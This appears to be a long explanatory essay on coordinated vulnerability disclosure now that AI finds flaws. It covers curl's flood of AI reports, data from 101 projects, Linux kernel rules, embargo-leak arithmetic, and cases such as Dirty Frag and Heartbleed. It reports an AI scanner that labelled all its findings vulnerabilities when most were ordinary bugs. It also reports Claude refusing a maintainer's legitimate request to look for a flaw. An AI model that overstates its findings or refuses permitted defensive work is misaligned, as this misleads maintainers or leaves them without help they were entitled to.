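After that discovery curl joined OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities in curl. AI developers have promised to pace their reports, but these came all at once, and Stenberg spread them over several days to spare his colleagues. As Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team's verdicts were:

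| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change suggested in the last case would have created the vulnerability that the finding described. Still, 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem, and Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality, though he thought they classified problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because the team had recently become stricter about what it accepted as a vulnerability. Nearly two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

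### Closing the inbox, then opening it to everyone

In July 2026 curl accepted no vulnerability reports. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. CVE rules require numbering authorities, such as curl, to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg thought a higher authority could step in if necessary, and none had to. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it.

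He said he would be surprised if attackers had gained anything, but he did not know. The pause still carried a risk, because anyone who found a serious flaw on 1 July had no private way to report it for a month, a third of a normal 90-day embargo. The flaws also remained after the pause. In his letter of 5 September, Stenberg described a long queue, mostly from Aisle, a company that searches for flaws with AI.

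In the second half of October, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day (Stenberg's letter of 24 October). The project therefore changed its disclosure policy on 26 October. Under the current rule, finders report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admitted that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but he accepted the risk because the maintainers were "brought to the brink" and such flaws were "not terrible".

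More than 90% of recent reports had been below high severity, so curl has adopted something close to full disclosure for most of its flaws. Its maintainers asked for this because they could not keep up, unlike the vendors who had full disclosure imposed on them by Bugtraq's finders after ignoring their reports. Stenberg also hoped to catch incomplete patches earlier. Whenever curl announced a set of flaws, researchers immediately used AI to look for similar mistakes and gaps in the fixes, and they could now do this before the release.

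Stenberg acknowledges in his slides that an attacker might combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The policy also relies on finders to judge severity correctly before they post, but he says they almost never understate it.

The curl maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but finders could then have got identifiers from outside issuers, with whom curl had already had trouble. Instead, the maintainers have adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and they invite anyone who disagrees to argue the case in public (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*).

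### Evidence from 101 projects

Liu and colleagues examined 120,918 bug reports filed publicly with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They chose 100 projects at random from popular ones on GitHub and added the Linux kernel. One AI model classified the reports, a second repeated the work, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements.

The researchers found signs of AI in 3,000 reports, or 2.5%. The share rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers could count a report only if the discussion mentioned AI or a maintainer suspected it.

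| | AI found the bug | A person found it and AI helped | No known AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 396 | 2,508 | 117,918 |
| Highly complete reports | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Maintainers' actions per report in 30 days | 0.93 | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Maintainers had confirmed about 25% of the reports in the dataset as valid, and many of the others never received a clear verdict. Among the reports that did receive one, those involving AI were valid about as often as others from the same project and quarter. Their validity rate is rising by almost five percentage points a quarter, which fits Stenberg's account. But the share of reports without a verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026.

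Maintainers were also more likely to confirm a bug if AI had helped to reproduce it. The odds were 2.25 times as high, after adjusting for the project and other differences. Help with diagnosis raised the odds by 42%, while help with writing the report made no clear difference. Maintainers still had to check evidence produced by AI. They rejected 24% of explicitly AI-generated test cases, compared with 5% of the others, though only 34 test cases were explicitly AI-generated.

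The last row of the table shows that bugs found by AI took up less of maintainers' time than other bugs, largely because maintainers ignored so many of them. Of 160 such reports closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had received no comment at all. The study did not cover vulnerability reports sent in private, and a maintainer can ignore an ordinary bug more safely than a possible vulnerability. Still, the study suggests that, besides exhausting maintainers, AI reports may lead them to stop reading and miss an important report.

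The researchers also tested their own advice by reporting 53 bugs that AI had found. They checked each one by hand, supplied a small test case and stayed available for questions. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. This confirmation rate is much higher than the quarter confirmed in the full dataset, but the comparison favors the researchers. Their bugs came from fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual input until it fails, and a crash is easier to confirm than a typical user's complaint.

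### Is repair now the limit?

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, argue that the scarce resource is now the capacity to check, patch and release, especially in open source. "Bugonomics" is their name for the economics of finding, proving and fixing bugs. In simplified form, their model is:

cost per accepted report = (searching + checking + preparing a repair + maintainers' review) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real)

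AI has greatly reduced the work of searching for vulnerabilities. But if it also produces many doubtful reports, the total work can still increase, because people have to check them all.

Their main example is a search for flaws in Firefox by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 proved to be vulnerabilities, or about one in five. Nobody has published the real costs, so for illustration they assume that the search cost between $5,000 and $20,000, and that an expert earning $100 to $250 an hour needed between half an hour and two hours to check each report. Searching would then cost $227 to $909 per vulnerability, and checking $255 to $2,545. Checking would cost far more at curl, where it can take days to check a report.

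The same arithmetic shows how a backlog can make maintainers miss a deadline. Suppose Larder's two volunteers can spare ten hours a week between them and need three hours to assess a report. They can handle about 3.3 reports a week. If seven arrive each week, 44 will be waiting after twelve weeks. If the volunteers take them in order, the next one will wait 13 weeks, and its 90-day deadline will pass before anyone has read it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) states the general rule: if AI multiplies the number of discoveries, the backlog will keep growing unless a project increases its capacity for repairs to match or reduces the number of reports it has to act on.

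Reading the most dangerous reports first would help, if maintainers could tell which those were. They can't rely on the labels that AI gives its own findings. Anthropic's scanner labeled all 45 of its findings in curl as vulnerabilities, and curl's team agreed that five of them were.

AI already writes some patches too, with mixed results. Some of the patches that came with the OSS-Scanner findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the repair. In the study by Liu and colleagues, maintainers used only 17% of explicitly AI-generated fixes and 21% of the others. Maintainers are also starting to use AI. It played a part in 0.07% of their replies in 2024 and 6.88% in August 2026, mostly in a few projects. If the tools keep improving, they may relieve some of the pressure, but somebody still has to take responsibility for what goes into the release.

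### Checking before sending

In a pilot project, GitHub and Microsoft did much of the checking before they contacted the maintainers. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). The findings came from Microsoft's MDASH system, which uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them.

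GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven people at Microsoft then confirmed each problem and worked out a solution, spending about two days on each project, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing program, said it used to take half an hour to an hour just to read and understand a security report, and these reports made the work much more efficient.

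This suggests that paid staff can take over much of the work. It does not show how much the pilot sped up repairs, because there was no comparison group and all six projects were already receiving support from a GitHub security fund. Only 14 of the 55 repairs had reached an official release, so most users were not yet protected by the other 41.

The security firm Mandiant also has people review its AI system's findings before they reach the vendor. Over ten months, the system generated tens of thousands of findings, which led to 12 CVE identifiers and another dozen reports still in progress, according to *Policy Pulse*. False alarms probably don't explain the whole difference, since flaws in a client's private code would not normally get an identifier. But if Mandiant had forwarded every finding, vendors would have had to sort them.

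### What do finders and volunteers owe each other?

Some maintainers had objected to the work of handling security reports before AI-written reports became good. Nick Wellnhofer was the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, a library that macOS and the Chrome browser used to read XML files. In June 2025 he announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug, making reports public immediately and fixing the flaws when he had time. Security reports were taking up several hours of his week, and most of the flaws were not critical. He expected the policy to make some companies that relied on libxml2 nervous, and hoped it would encourage them to contribute. He stopped maintaining the library later that year.

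The objection to Wellnhofer's policy is that it hurts large companies' customers more than the companies themselves. A large company can pay someone to patch its own copy of libxml2, but its customers have to wait for the fix while attackers read the report. Wellnhofer could reply that an embargo protects nobody if the only person who can write the patch doesn't have time. curl's maintainers adopted part of his policy 16 months later, but they still keep serious flaws private.

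In the autumn of 2025 the developers of FFmpeg, a free library that much video software uses, had a similar quarrel with Google. Google's AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw in FFmpeg's code for a video format from 1990s computer games. The developers fixed it, but complained that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find bugs in volunteers' work, setting a 90-day deadline and leaving them to write the patch. They wanted Google to send patches or money.

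Google's defenders replied that the flaw existed whether or not Google reported it, and that a careful report was itself a contribution. The format's age offered little protection, because FFmpeg would open files in that format automatically and an attacker can choose which kind of file to send.

That is a good reason to report the flaw, but not a reason for Google to leave the repair to volunteers. Checking a report and drafting a patch take time, and Google can pay its staff to do both. Microsoft's pilot shows that a large company can manage this. The maintainers would still have to review the patch, which might be wrong, so it would save them only some of the work. But few maintainers would want an individual who finds one flaw in her spare time to stay silent because she cannot write a patch.

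Stenberg agrees that volunteers have no legal duty to fix flaws, but he feels obliged to because users trust curl and he and some colleagues sell support for it. Most projects have no such income. Technology companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. The money could pay for some checking and repairs, but it has to cover a very large number of projects.

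### Strain on the National Vulnerability Database

A confirmed flaw makes work for other people too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds details to CVE records, such as a severity score and a list of affected versions. Many companies' scanning tools depend on these details. NIST had been falling behind since early 2024, and in April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every record. It now gives priority to flaws that CISA lists as under attack, flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws in software that it classes as critical. Others still appear in the database, but NIST does not routinely analyse them.

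FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast in February 2026 that about 59,000 CVE records would appear that year, more than in any earlier year. The true number looks much higher. Roughly 88,000 of the 176,384 entries that Mosk counted date from 2024 and 2025, which leaves about as many for the first ten months of 2026. The Linux kernel project also adds to the total by assigning CVE numbers generously, so AI is not the only cause.

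For a flaw outside NIST's priorities, administrators may have only the severity rating from the authority that assigned the identifier, often the vendor. curl's maintainers, who once had to dispute a score in NIST's database, may prefer this. But curl describes severity only in words, from low to critical, so a company whose tools sort flaws by numerical score may have no score to use. If another vendor plays down a serious flaw, NIST is now less likely to publish a higher rating.

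## Does secrecy still buy time when others can run the same model?

The finder of the Larder flaw and the library's maintainers kept quiet for seven weeks because nobody else seemed likely to find it in that time. But if she found it by asking an AI model to search the library, anyone else can ask the same model. In spring 2026, open-source maintainers began arguing about whether a flaw found this way is secret at all.

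### The argument on oss-security

Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, free software that companies use to run their own clouds. On 28 April he posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Stanley (2026) wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with a large language model (LLM). If they could, he saw no point in handling such flaws under embargo.

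Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied the next day that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws while the first report was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior Linux kernel developer, said that duplicate reports of kernel flaws arrived within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, gave the thread's only figure, estimating that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were being reported more than once.

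That is well above the 10% or 20% that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome and Android in 2017. But it is a developer's rough impression of one project, and Lang and Kroah-Hartman gave no counts.

Stanley also worried that AI companies train their models on users' prompts, so one finder's discovery might turn up in a stranger's results. This is the weaker part of his argument. Greg Dahlman, another subscriber, thought even a 90-day embargo was probably too short for this to be the main concern, because training a new model takes longer (Dahlman, 2026). Stanley's colleagues told him new data took about six months to reach a model, and that AI companies promised in some business contracts to keep customers' data separate. Duplicate discoveries can also occur without a leak, because two people who give the same model the same code can get similar answers.

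Dahlman objected to treating all AI-found flaws alike. Someone might find one flaw by running a small model on a desktop computer, while Anthropic might find another by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing, a search few people could repeat. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, thought the model's strength mattered less than the researcher's determination, because someone could run a small model several times and help it investigate further. Tarreau (2026) had predicted months earlier that embargoes would end. He was already merging fixes and releasing them immediately, after removing unneeded details from the descriptions.

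Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) argued against embargoes for flaws found by AI because maintainers cannot know who else has used the same tool. An honest second finder would send them a duplicate report, but an attacker could use the flaw against users while the maintainers are still keeping it secret. He added that secrecy takes work and can delay the patch, so he would repair these flaws in public.

A company called ROI AI, which had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, disagreed. It argued that public reports put maintainers under more time pressure and helped attackers. It also said that one of its most effective methods was using LLMs to collect flaws that engineers had described in public (ROI AI, 2026). It doubted that duplicates were common, because OpenStack had not called any of its reports a duplicate. That is weak evidence, since a busy maintainer may not reply. But the proposal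 can discourage reporting. OpenStack had made one of the company's serious reports public, and ROI AI said it would not have reported the flaw if it had known that would happen.

In a second post, Stanley (2026) said his difficulties were partly practical. His team was handling so many private reports that it was breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were also using public AI services to write patches for flaws that were supposed to be secret, and some resisted being told to stop. Stanley thought more people could help if reports were public, while Dahlman expected publicity to interrupt developers and slow them down. Nobody in the thread had measured either effect. Stanley did not adopt his own proposal in full. He would keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, and to be careful with shared AI services when they did keep one.

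### What the Linux kernel now asks

The kernel's developers went further, with Linus Torvalds proposing on 6 May a rule that any security bug found by AI be treated as public. He meant bugs that someone could find with fairly standard tools, not those that took special hardware or a state's resources. Kroah-Hartman said that after two months of duplicate reports he would "violently agree".

Joshua Peisach (2026), replying in *Documentation*, objected that a bug is not widely known just because anyone could find it. He compared such a bug to a needle in a haystack and argued that announcing it would draw attention to something few people, if any, had noticed. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains a limited number of bugs.

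The developers merged their new guidance on 15 May (Larabel, 2026, *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation For What Qualifies As A Security Bug*). Torvalds then wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". He also wanted them off the private security list because nobody outside it could see what others had submitted, so maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes they had merged weeks earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*).

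The table sets out the rules in *Security bugs*, the kernel's guidance for people who report flaws.

| | Found with AI | Found without AI and not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| How the finder must treat the bug | As public | As private, if it is an urgent security bug |
| The reproducer, which triggers the bug | Say that one exists, and send it privately if maintainers ask | Send it with the private report |
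| When the fix comes out | Immediately | As soon as possible, but a reporter or affected party may ask for up to 7 days' delay, or 14 in exceptional cases |

The 7 days begin when a sound fix exists and the release process starts, not when the report arrives. The developers accept a delay only to give people time to test the fix and coordinate a large rollout. They also ask finders not to contact the Linux distributors' private list until a maintainer has accepted a fix.

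The developers left Torvalds's exception for unusually expensive searches out of the final text. They tell finders to treat an AI-found bug as public even if they have valid reasons to think it isn't, because several researchers keep reporting such bugs to the security team at once, "often on the same day". The rule is simple to apply, but it treats Dahlman's expensive flaw the same as one a hobbyist could find in an afternoon.

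Withholding the reproducer partly answers Peisach, since an attacker who reads the report still has to work out how to trigger the bug. The guidance is less clear about how much of the report to publish. One passage is written as if the report will go to a public list. Under the instructions for AI assistants later in the document, the patch goes to the public list, but the report and the reproducer go only to the maintainers.

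### A 90-day embargo at a faster rate

At a rediscovery rate of 5% a year, a 90-day embargo had a 1.3% chance of failing. Suppose instead that other people find a given flaw on average once every 30 days. The same formula then gives

1 − e^(−90/30) = 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%.

The 30-day figure is only an illustration, and a second finder may not be an attacker. The table shows how much that matters, and includes the 47 days between the report of Larder's flaw and the release of its patch.

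| Length of embargo | Chance that anyone else finds the flaw | Chance that an attacker does, if one finder in 10 is an attacker | The same, if one in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 14 days | 37% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 47 days | 79% | 14.5% | 1.6% |
| 90 days | 95% | 25.9% | 3.0% |

If one finder in ten is an attacker, a 90-day embargo does more harm than immediate full publication only if secret attacks would do more than about four times as much damage as the attacks that publication would cause. If one in a hundred is, the threshold is about 34 times. So even if others rediscover flaws very quickly, we can't tell whether an embargo does more harm than publication without some idea of who those finders are. A shorter embargo helps in every column, if the maintainers can finish a patch in time.

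Samba's experience suggests a slower rate of rediscovery than once in 30 days. If a third of its bugs are found again during a 90-day embargo, the average wait for a second finder is about 220 days, or about 74 days if its bugs typically stay private for only 30 days. Either figure could be wrong, because Bagnall did not say how long the bugs stay private and maintainers mostly stop receiving duplicates once a fix is public.

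An average can also hide large differences between flaws. Several people may report one Samba bug in the same week because any model can find it, while nobody else may find a different bug for years. An embargo is nearly useless for the first bug and very useful for the second. Maintainers would need to know which kind they had, and a duplicate report is one of the few signs. ROI AI suggested using duplicates to decide which flaws to fix first. Bachmeyer agreed that this might be useful, and thought duplicates could also show maintainers when to give up an embargo.

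To replace the invented 30 days with a real rate, projects would have to publish the dates of the first and later reports for every valid flaw, including those that only one person reported. They would also have to record which model each finder used and roughly what the search cost. These records would not reveal attackers, who don't file reports. Researchers could look for attackers using Bilge and Dumitras's method, and compare flaws found with AI to the rest.

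### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Even if nobody else would have found a flaw on their own, an outsider can learn about it from the patch, as Strickland warned SCO in 1994.

At the end of April 2026, researchers at the security firm Theori made public a Linux flaw called Copy Fail. Hyunwoo Kim saw immediately that the fix was not enough, and found two related flaws, together known as Dirty Frag, that could let an ordinary user become root. He followed the usual practice of the kernel's networking developers, which is to repair a bug openly but without fuss, and to tell only a closed list of security engineers why the repair matters. Kaufman (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) and posts by the people involved give these dates:

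| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Kim reports both flaws privately to the kernel's maintainers and sends patches to a public mailing list |
| Nine hours after Kim's report of the first flaw | Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports the same flaw |
| 5 May | Date of the kernel's patch for the first flaw |
| 7 May | Kim gives the distributors full details, intending to publish on 12 May |
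| 7 May | Someone outside the embargo publishes the first flaw with an exploit |
| 7 May | Kim publishes everything, with the distributors' agreement; the second flaw has no patch |
| 13 May | Kim reports that the patch of 5 May had accidentally opened another hole |

News reports raised the possibility of a leak. A researcher who calls himself SiCk replied that at least one of the exploits in circulation, his own, came from the public patch. Brad Spengler, who had accused the kernel's developers of hiding security fixes in 2008, had publicly pointed out that the patch resembled the one for Copy Fail. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) said that he then read the patch, recognised the flaw and built an exploit. He said he had had no contact with anyone in the embargo and did not know about the 12 May date. He apologised to Kim.

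The distributors could not have prevented this by keeping the secret better. Everyone they told may have kept quiet, but the patch had been public for two days. Once the first exploit was out, users also lost the protection of the embargo on the second flaw, which had no patch.

SiCk did not mention using AI, and people with his skills were reading patches long before 2026. But AI might let someone with less skill check every patch as it appears. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who blogs about technology, gave the Dirty Frag patch to three leading models and asked whether it looked like a security fix. All three answered yes. When he removed the description and left only the changed code, Gemini's answer was a definite yes, ChatGPT's was probably yes and Claude's was probably no. Kaufman warned that he had run each test only once and had no control group of ordinary patches. He therefore could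 not tell how often the models would raise false alarms, which someone watching thousands of kernel changes would need to know.

The test suggests that Tarreau gains something by leaving details out of his descriptions. But this old defence gets weaker as models get better at reading code without the help of a description.

The last row of the table shows a danger of repairing flaws quickly. The 5 May patch opened a hole that became known as Fragnesia and lasted about nine days, by Kim's estimate, quoted in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026). Public review did not catch it in time. Maintainers might also have missed it in a slower, private repair, but they have less time to test when they have a week instead of a month.

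### Ten minutes after a public fix

Anil Madhavapeddy maintains software for the OCaml programming language. In August 2026 the trading firm Jane Street privately reported a flaw to him in cohttp, a library for building web servers. Someone had used Claude Fable to find the flaw, which could let a visitor read files the server was not meant to share.

Before he studied the report in detail, Madhavapeddy told his own AI tools roughly what sort of problem to look for. Claude refused for safety reasons, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. His tools then took less than a minute to produce a working exploit against a local test server. He concluded that a rumour of the flaw would have been enough for an attacker (Madhavapeddy, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*).

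He then proposed the code change publicly so more people could check the fix. Within about ten minutes, someone was sending his website requests that matched the flaw. He took this as a sign that automated systems were watching public code for security fixes.

Madhavapeddy's request may well have prompted the probes, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Attackers' scanners probe websites for this very common type of flaw all the time. He did not report how many similar probes his site had received on an ordinary day, or in the ten minutes before he opened the request. He also did not say that any of them succeeded. A better test would be to publish harmless changes that look like fixes for unusual flaws, and watch several servers for matching probes.

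Madhavapeddy's own experiment is stronger evidence, because he saw the exploit work. It also shows that a hint helps. He cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an AI agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with their public descriptions and 7% without them. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so they may need less help. Still, a vague public warning now helps attackers more than it did in 2000, when rain forest puppy worried about such warnings.

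Bagnall argued instead that if an attacker can start turning a patch into an exploit within minutes of the first fix, it matters more that everyone ships the fix together. He thought the value of secrecy might depend on how people install the software. His colleagues' workstations updated curl automatically, while some engineers at his company seemed to spend all their time planning OpenStack upgrades. Secrecy before a release can do a lot for users who have to plan their upgrades, but those whose software updates itself need little warning.

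### How soon do attacks begin?

Google's security firm Mandiant measures the time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, meaning the first known attack came on average a day before the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the average for 2025 at −7 days.

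A negative number means that the attack came before the patch. It does not mean that attackers beat the patch in most cases. Suppose that attackers use ten flaws, nine of them five days after the patch and one 115 days before it. The average is then

(9 × 5 − 115) ÷ 10 = −7 days,

although nine of the ten attacks began after the patch. The figure also leaves out every flaw that nobody is known to have attacked, which is nearly all of them.

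Madhavapeddy cites the average of −7 days as a sign that AI has changed the balance. But Kutscher, who leads Mandiant's consulting work, did not consider breaches in 2025 the direct result of AI. Most of the successful intrusions Mandiant investigated still came from basic human and organisational failures. The average had also already fallen from 63 days to below zero by 2024, when AI models were much weaker.

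VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, added 495 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited on or before the day the CVE record appeared | 28.93% | 23.43% |
| Median time from the CVE record to evidence of exploitation | 120 days | 80 days |

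VulnCheck's median can be 80 days while Mandiant's average is negative, because the companies collect different cases and start counting from different events. A few attacks that began long before the patch also lower an average much more than a median.

If attackers were often using AI to find embargoed flaws, the share exploited on or before publication should have risen, but it fell. This is some of the best evidence that embargoes have not already collapsed. However, secret attacks may take months to come to light, and the figures stop in June, before Madhavapeddy's case and the wave of reports that curl received in the autumn.

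The shorter median is consistent with attackers getting faster after publication. Madhavapeddy cites two cases from 2026 in which attacks began 9 and 20 hours after publication, the first with no public exploit to copy. But around 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, about as many as in earlier periods, while the number of new CVE records was 45% higher than in the previous six months.

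Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI, or 1.3%, almost the same proportion as for flaws in general. He thought it was too early to conclude much from this. It would help to know whether attackers began using any of the 14 while the maintainers were still keeping them secret.

### Valsorda, Kaufman and Red Hat

Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for Go, a programming language developed at Google. He taught new members that they could ignore an ordinary bug report but never a vulnerability report. A finder who reported a flaw privately gave the maintainers both the discovery and time to fix it before attackers knew. In return, they owed the finder a prompt response and credit.

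In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argued in June that neither outside reports nor secrecy is very useful now. Maintainers can run an LLM themselves, and so can attackers, who don't need to wait for an announcement. He conceded that not everyone had access to the best models, but expected open ones to catch up within one to three months. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and he thought a stranger's report helped maintainers with that no more than raw model output. He had recently thought that curl's month-long pause on reports went too far. He was still uncomfortable with it, but could no longer show that answering reports was the best way for maintainers to protect users.

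Valsorda also expected attackers to have the same trouble sorting real flaws from false ones. If he is right, a checked report is still worth keeping secret, because it would save an attacker that work. The kernel's developers seem to recognise this when they ask finders not to publish reproducers. But an attacker needs only one working flaw and can test each candidate by trying it, while maintainers have to assess every report and fix the real flaws without breaking the software.

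Kaufman, writing the day after Dirty Frag became public, thought that AI was undermining both usual ways of handling a flaw. Kernel developers who quietly fix bugs in public rely on nobody noticing the important fixes among so many changes. Models can check each change at little expense, and the growing number of security fixes makes checking more worthwhile. Vendors who use a long embargo rely on nobody else finding the flaw, but Chen needed only nine hours. Kaufman added that an embargo can make a flaw seem less urgent than it is and limits who can work on the repair. He tentatively favoured very short embargoes that get shorter over time, since AI can also help maintainers write and test patches faster.

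In October, Red Hat's Emily Fox defended the older process in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026). She argued that however fast AI finds flaws and creates exploits, disclosure still needs a process driven by people and by trust. As a distributor, Red Hat has an obvious interest in this, and so do its customers, especially those who cannot update within a day. Dirty Frag shows the limit of her argument, because trust can only stop people from breaking an embargo they know about, and SiCk did not know about this one.

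Fox and Kaufman are partly talking about different stages of the work. Most of the new evidence is against staying silent for long while maintainers write a patch, because that is when Lang's duplicates arrive. Advance notice to distributors takes only a few days, and Bagnall's argument is a reason to think it has become more valuable. The kernel's rules allow such a short delay for flaws found without AI but not for flaws found with it, although a distributor's users need the patch just as much in either case.

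If Larder's finder had used an AI model, the maintainers could reasonably aim to finish in two weeks instead of 47 days. At the illustrative rate of one new finder a month, that would cut the chance of rediscovery from 79% to 37%. The maintainers could give the distributors the last few days, but they would have to write and test the patch in private. If they posted it for public review first, as Kim and Madhavapeddy did, someone could build an exploit before the distributors had a package ready.

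## Can a flaw be kept secret among many organisations?

Like Larder, PHP reaches most of its users through other people's packages, but on a far larger scale. The programming language is used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Volker Dusch, who works on security for the PHP Foundation, told Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the PHP project ships only source code. A fix has to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the official images on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software, and then through all the images other people have built on those.

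Firms that filter web traffic, such as Cloudflare, can protect sites that have not patched yet, but they need to know beforehand what to block. If PHP's developers warned none of these organisations, attackers could start studying the patch as soon as the people packaging it did, and users would stay exposed until the slowest supplier in their chain had finished. So the developers have to tell many organisations about the flaw, and any of them could leak it.

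### How quickly the risk adds up

Suppose that each of *n* organisations has the same chance *p* of letting the secret out during an embargo, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Organisations that know | Chance of a leak if *p* is 0.1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |

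For 100 organisations to have a 90% chance of keeping a flaw secret, each could leak only about one embargo in 950. That is hard for a company where dozens of engineers, managers and support staff may need to know about the flaw.

The length of the embargo matters too. Suppose each organisation that knows a secret leaks it on average once in 10,000 days, a rate invented for illustration. If 100 organisations know for 70 days, the chance of a leak is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. If five know for all 70 days and the other 95 hear only in the last week, the chance falls to about 10%. This difference is why coordinators usually tell a few organisations early and most of them late. But a distributor told a week ahead has only that week to build and test packages for every version it supports.

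### vendor-sec and linux-distros

For years, distributors of Linux and other free systems discussed unpublished flaws on a private mailing list called vendor-sec. In March 2011 its administrator, Marcus Meissner of the Linux company SUSE, announced that an intruder had broken into the server and apparently been reading the list's mail for weeks. The intruder soon returned and wrecked the machine, and the list closed permanently. As with Zardoz, one break-in had exposed every secret the members shared, even if none of them had leaked anything.

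Alexander Peslyak, a security developer known as Solar Designer, set up a replacement later that year. The server for the new list, linux-distros, encrypts each message separately for each member. Peslyak also limited how long a flaw reported to the list could be kept secret. For most of the list's history, the maximum has been about two weeks, with less than one week preferred where possible.

Under a short limit, an intruder who reads the list gets a few days' worth of unpatched flaws instead of several months' worth. The limit also gives finders a reason to prepare the patch in a small group before they tell the distributors. But the list is little help with a flaw that takes the distributors themselves months to repair.

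### DNS, Heartbleed and Spectre

Early in 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. The flaw could let an attacker send people to a false site. It was in the system's design, so nearly every vendor of DNS software had to fix it. Sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters in March to plan the work, and on 8 July the vendors released their patches together, with no leak beforehand.

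The vendors kept the secret for more than three months before the patches came out. Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his talk on 6 August, so that users would have a month to patch. On 21 July, 13 days after the patches came out, Thomas Dullien published a guess that was close to the truth. Kaminsky had not briefed him, but he knew roughly where to look. Matasano, a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed, accidentally published a post confirming the guess. The firm soon deleted the post, but copies spread, and working exploits appeared within days.

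The trouble with the disclosure of Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw of 2014, was that some companies heard about it before others. Google, one of its two finders, patched its own servers before it told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. Cloudflare also had about a week's notice. Amazon and Yahoo had none, and on the day of the announcement people showed that they could read Yahoo users' passwords. Early notice seems to have depended largely on personal contacts. OpenSSL's developers had planned to publish on 9 April but moved the date to the 7th after a second report arrived, from Codenomicon. They reasoned that if two parties had found the flaw at nearly the same time, others might too.

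Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws that Project Zero reported in June 2017, required changes to processors, operating systems, browsers and cloud services. The companies involved agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, but Linux's developers had to make a large change to the kernel in public. Because the change slowed computers down, observers suspected that it closed a serious hole. *The Register* reported the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day. Even after seven months, many of the people who had to respond were unprepared. FreeBSD's developers had heard only in late December, and Intel later told members of Congress that it had not warned the US government's response team.

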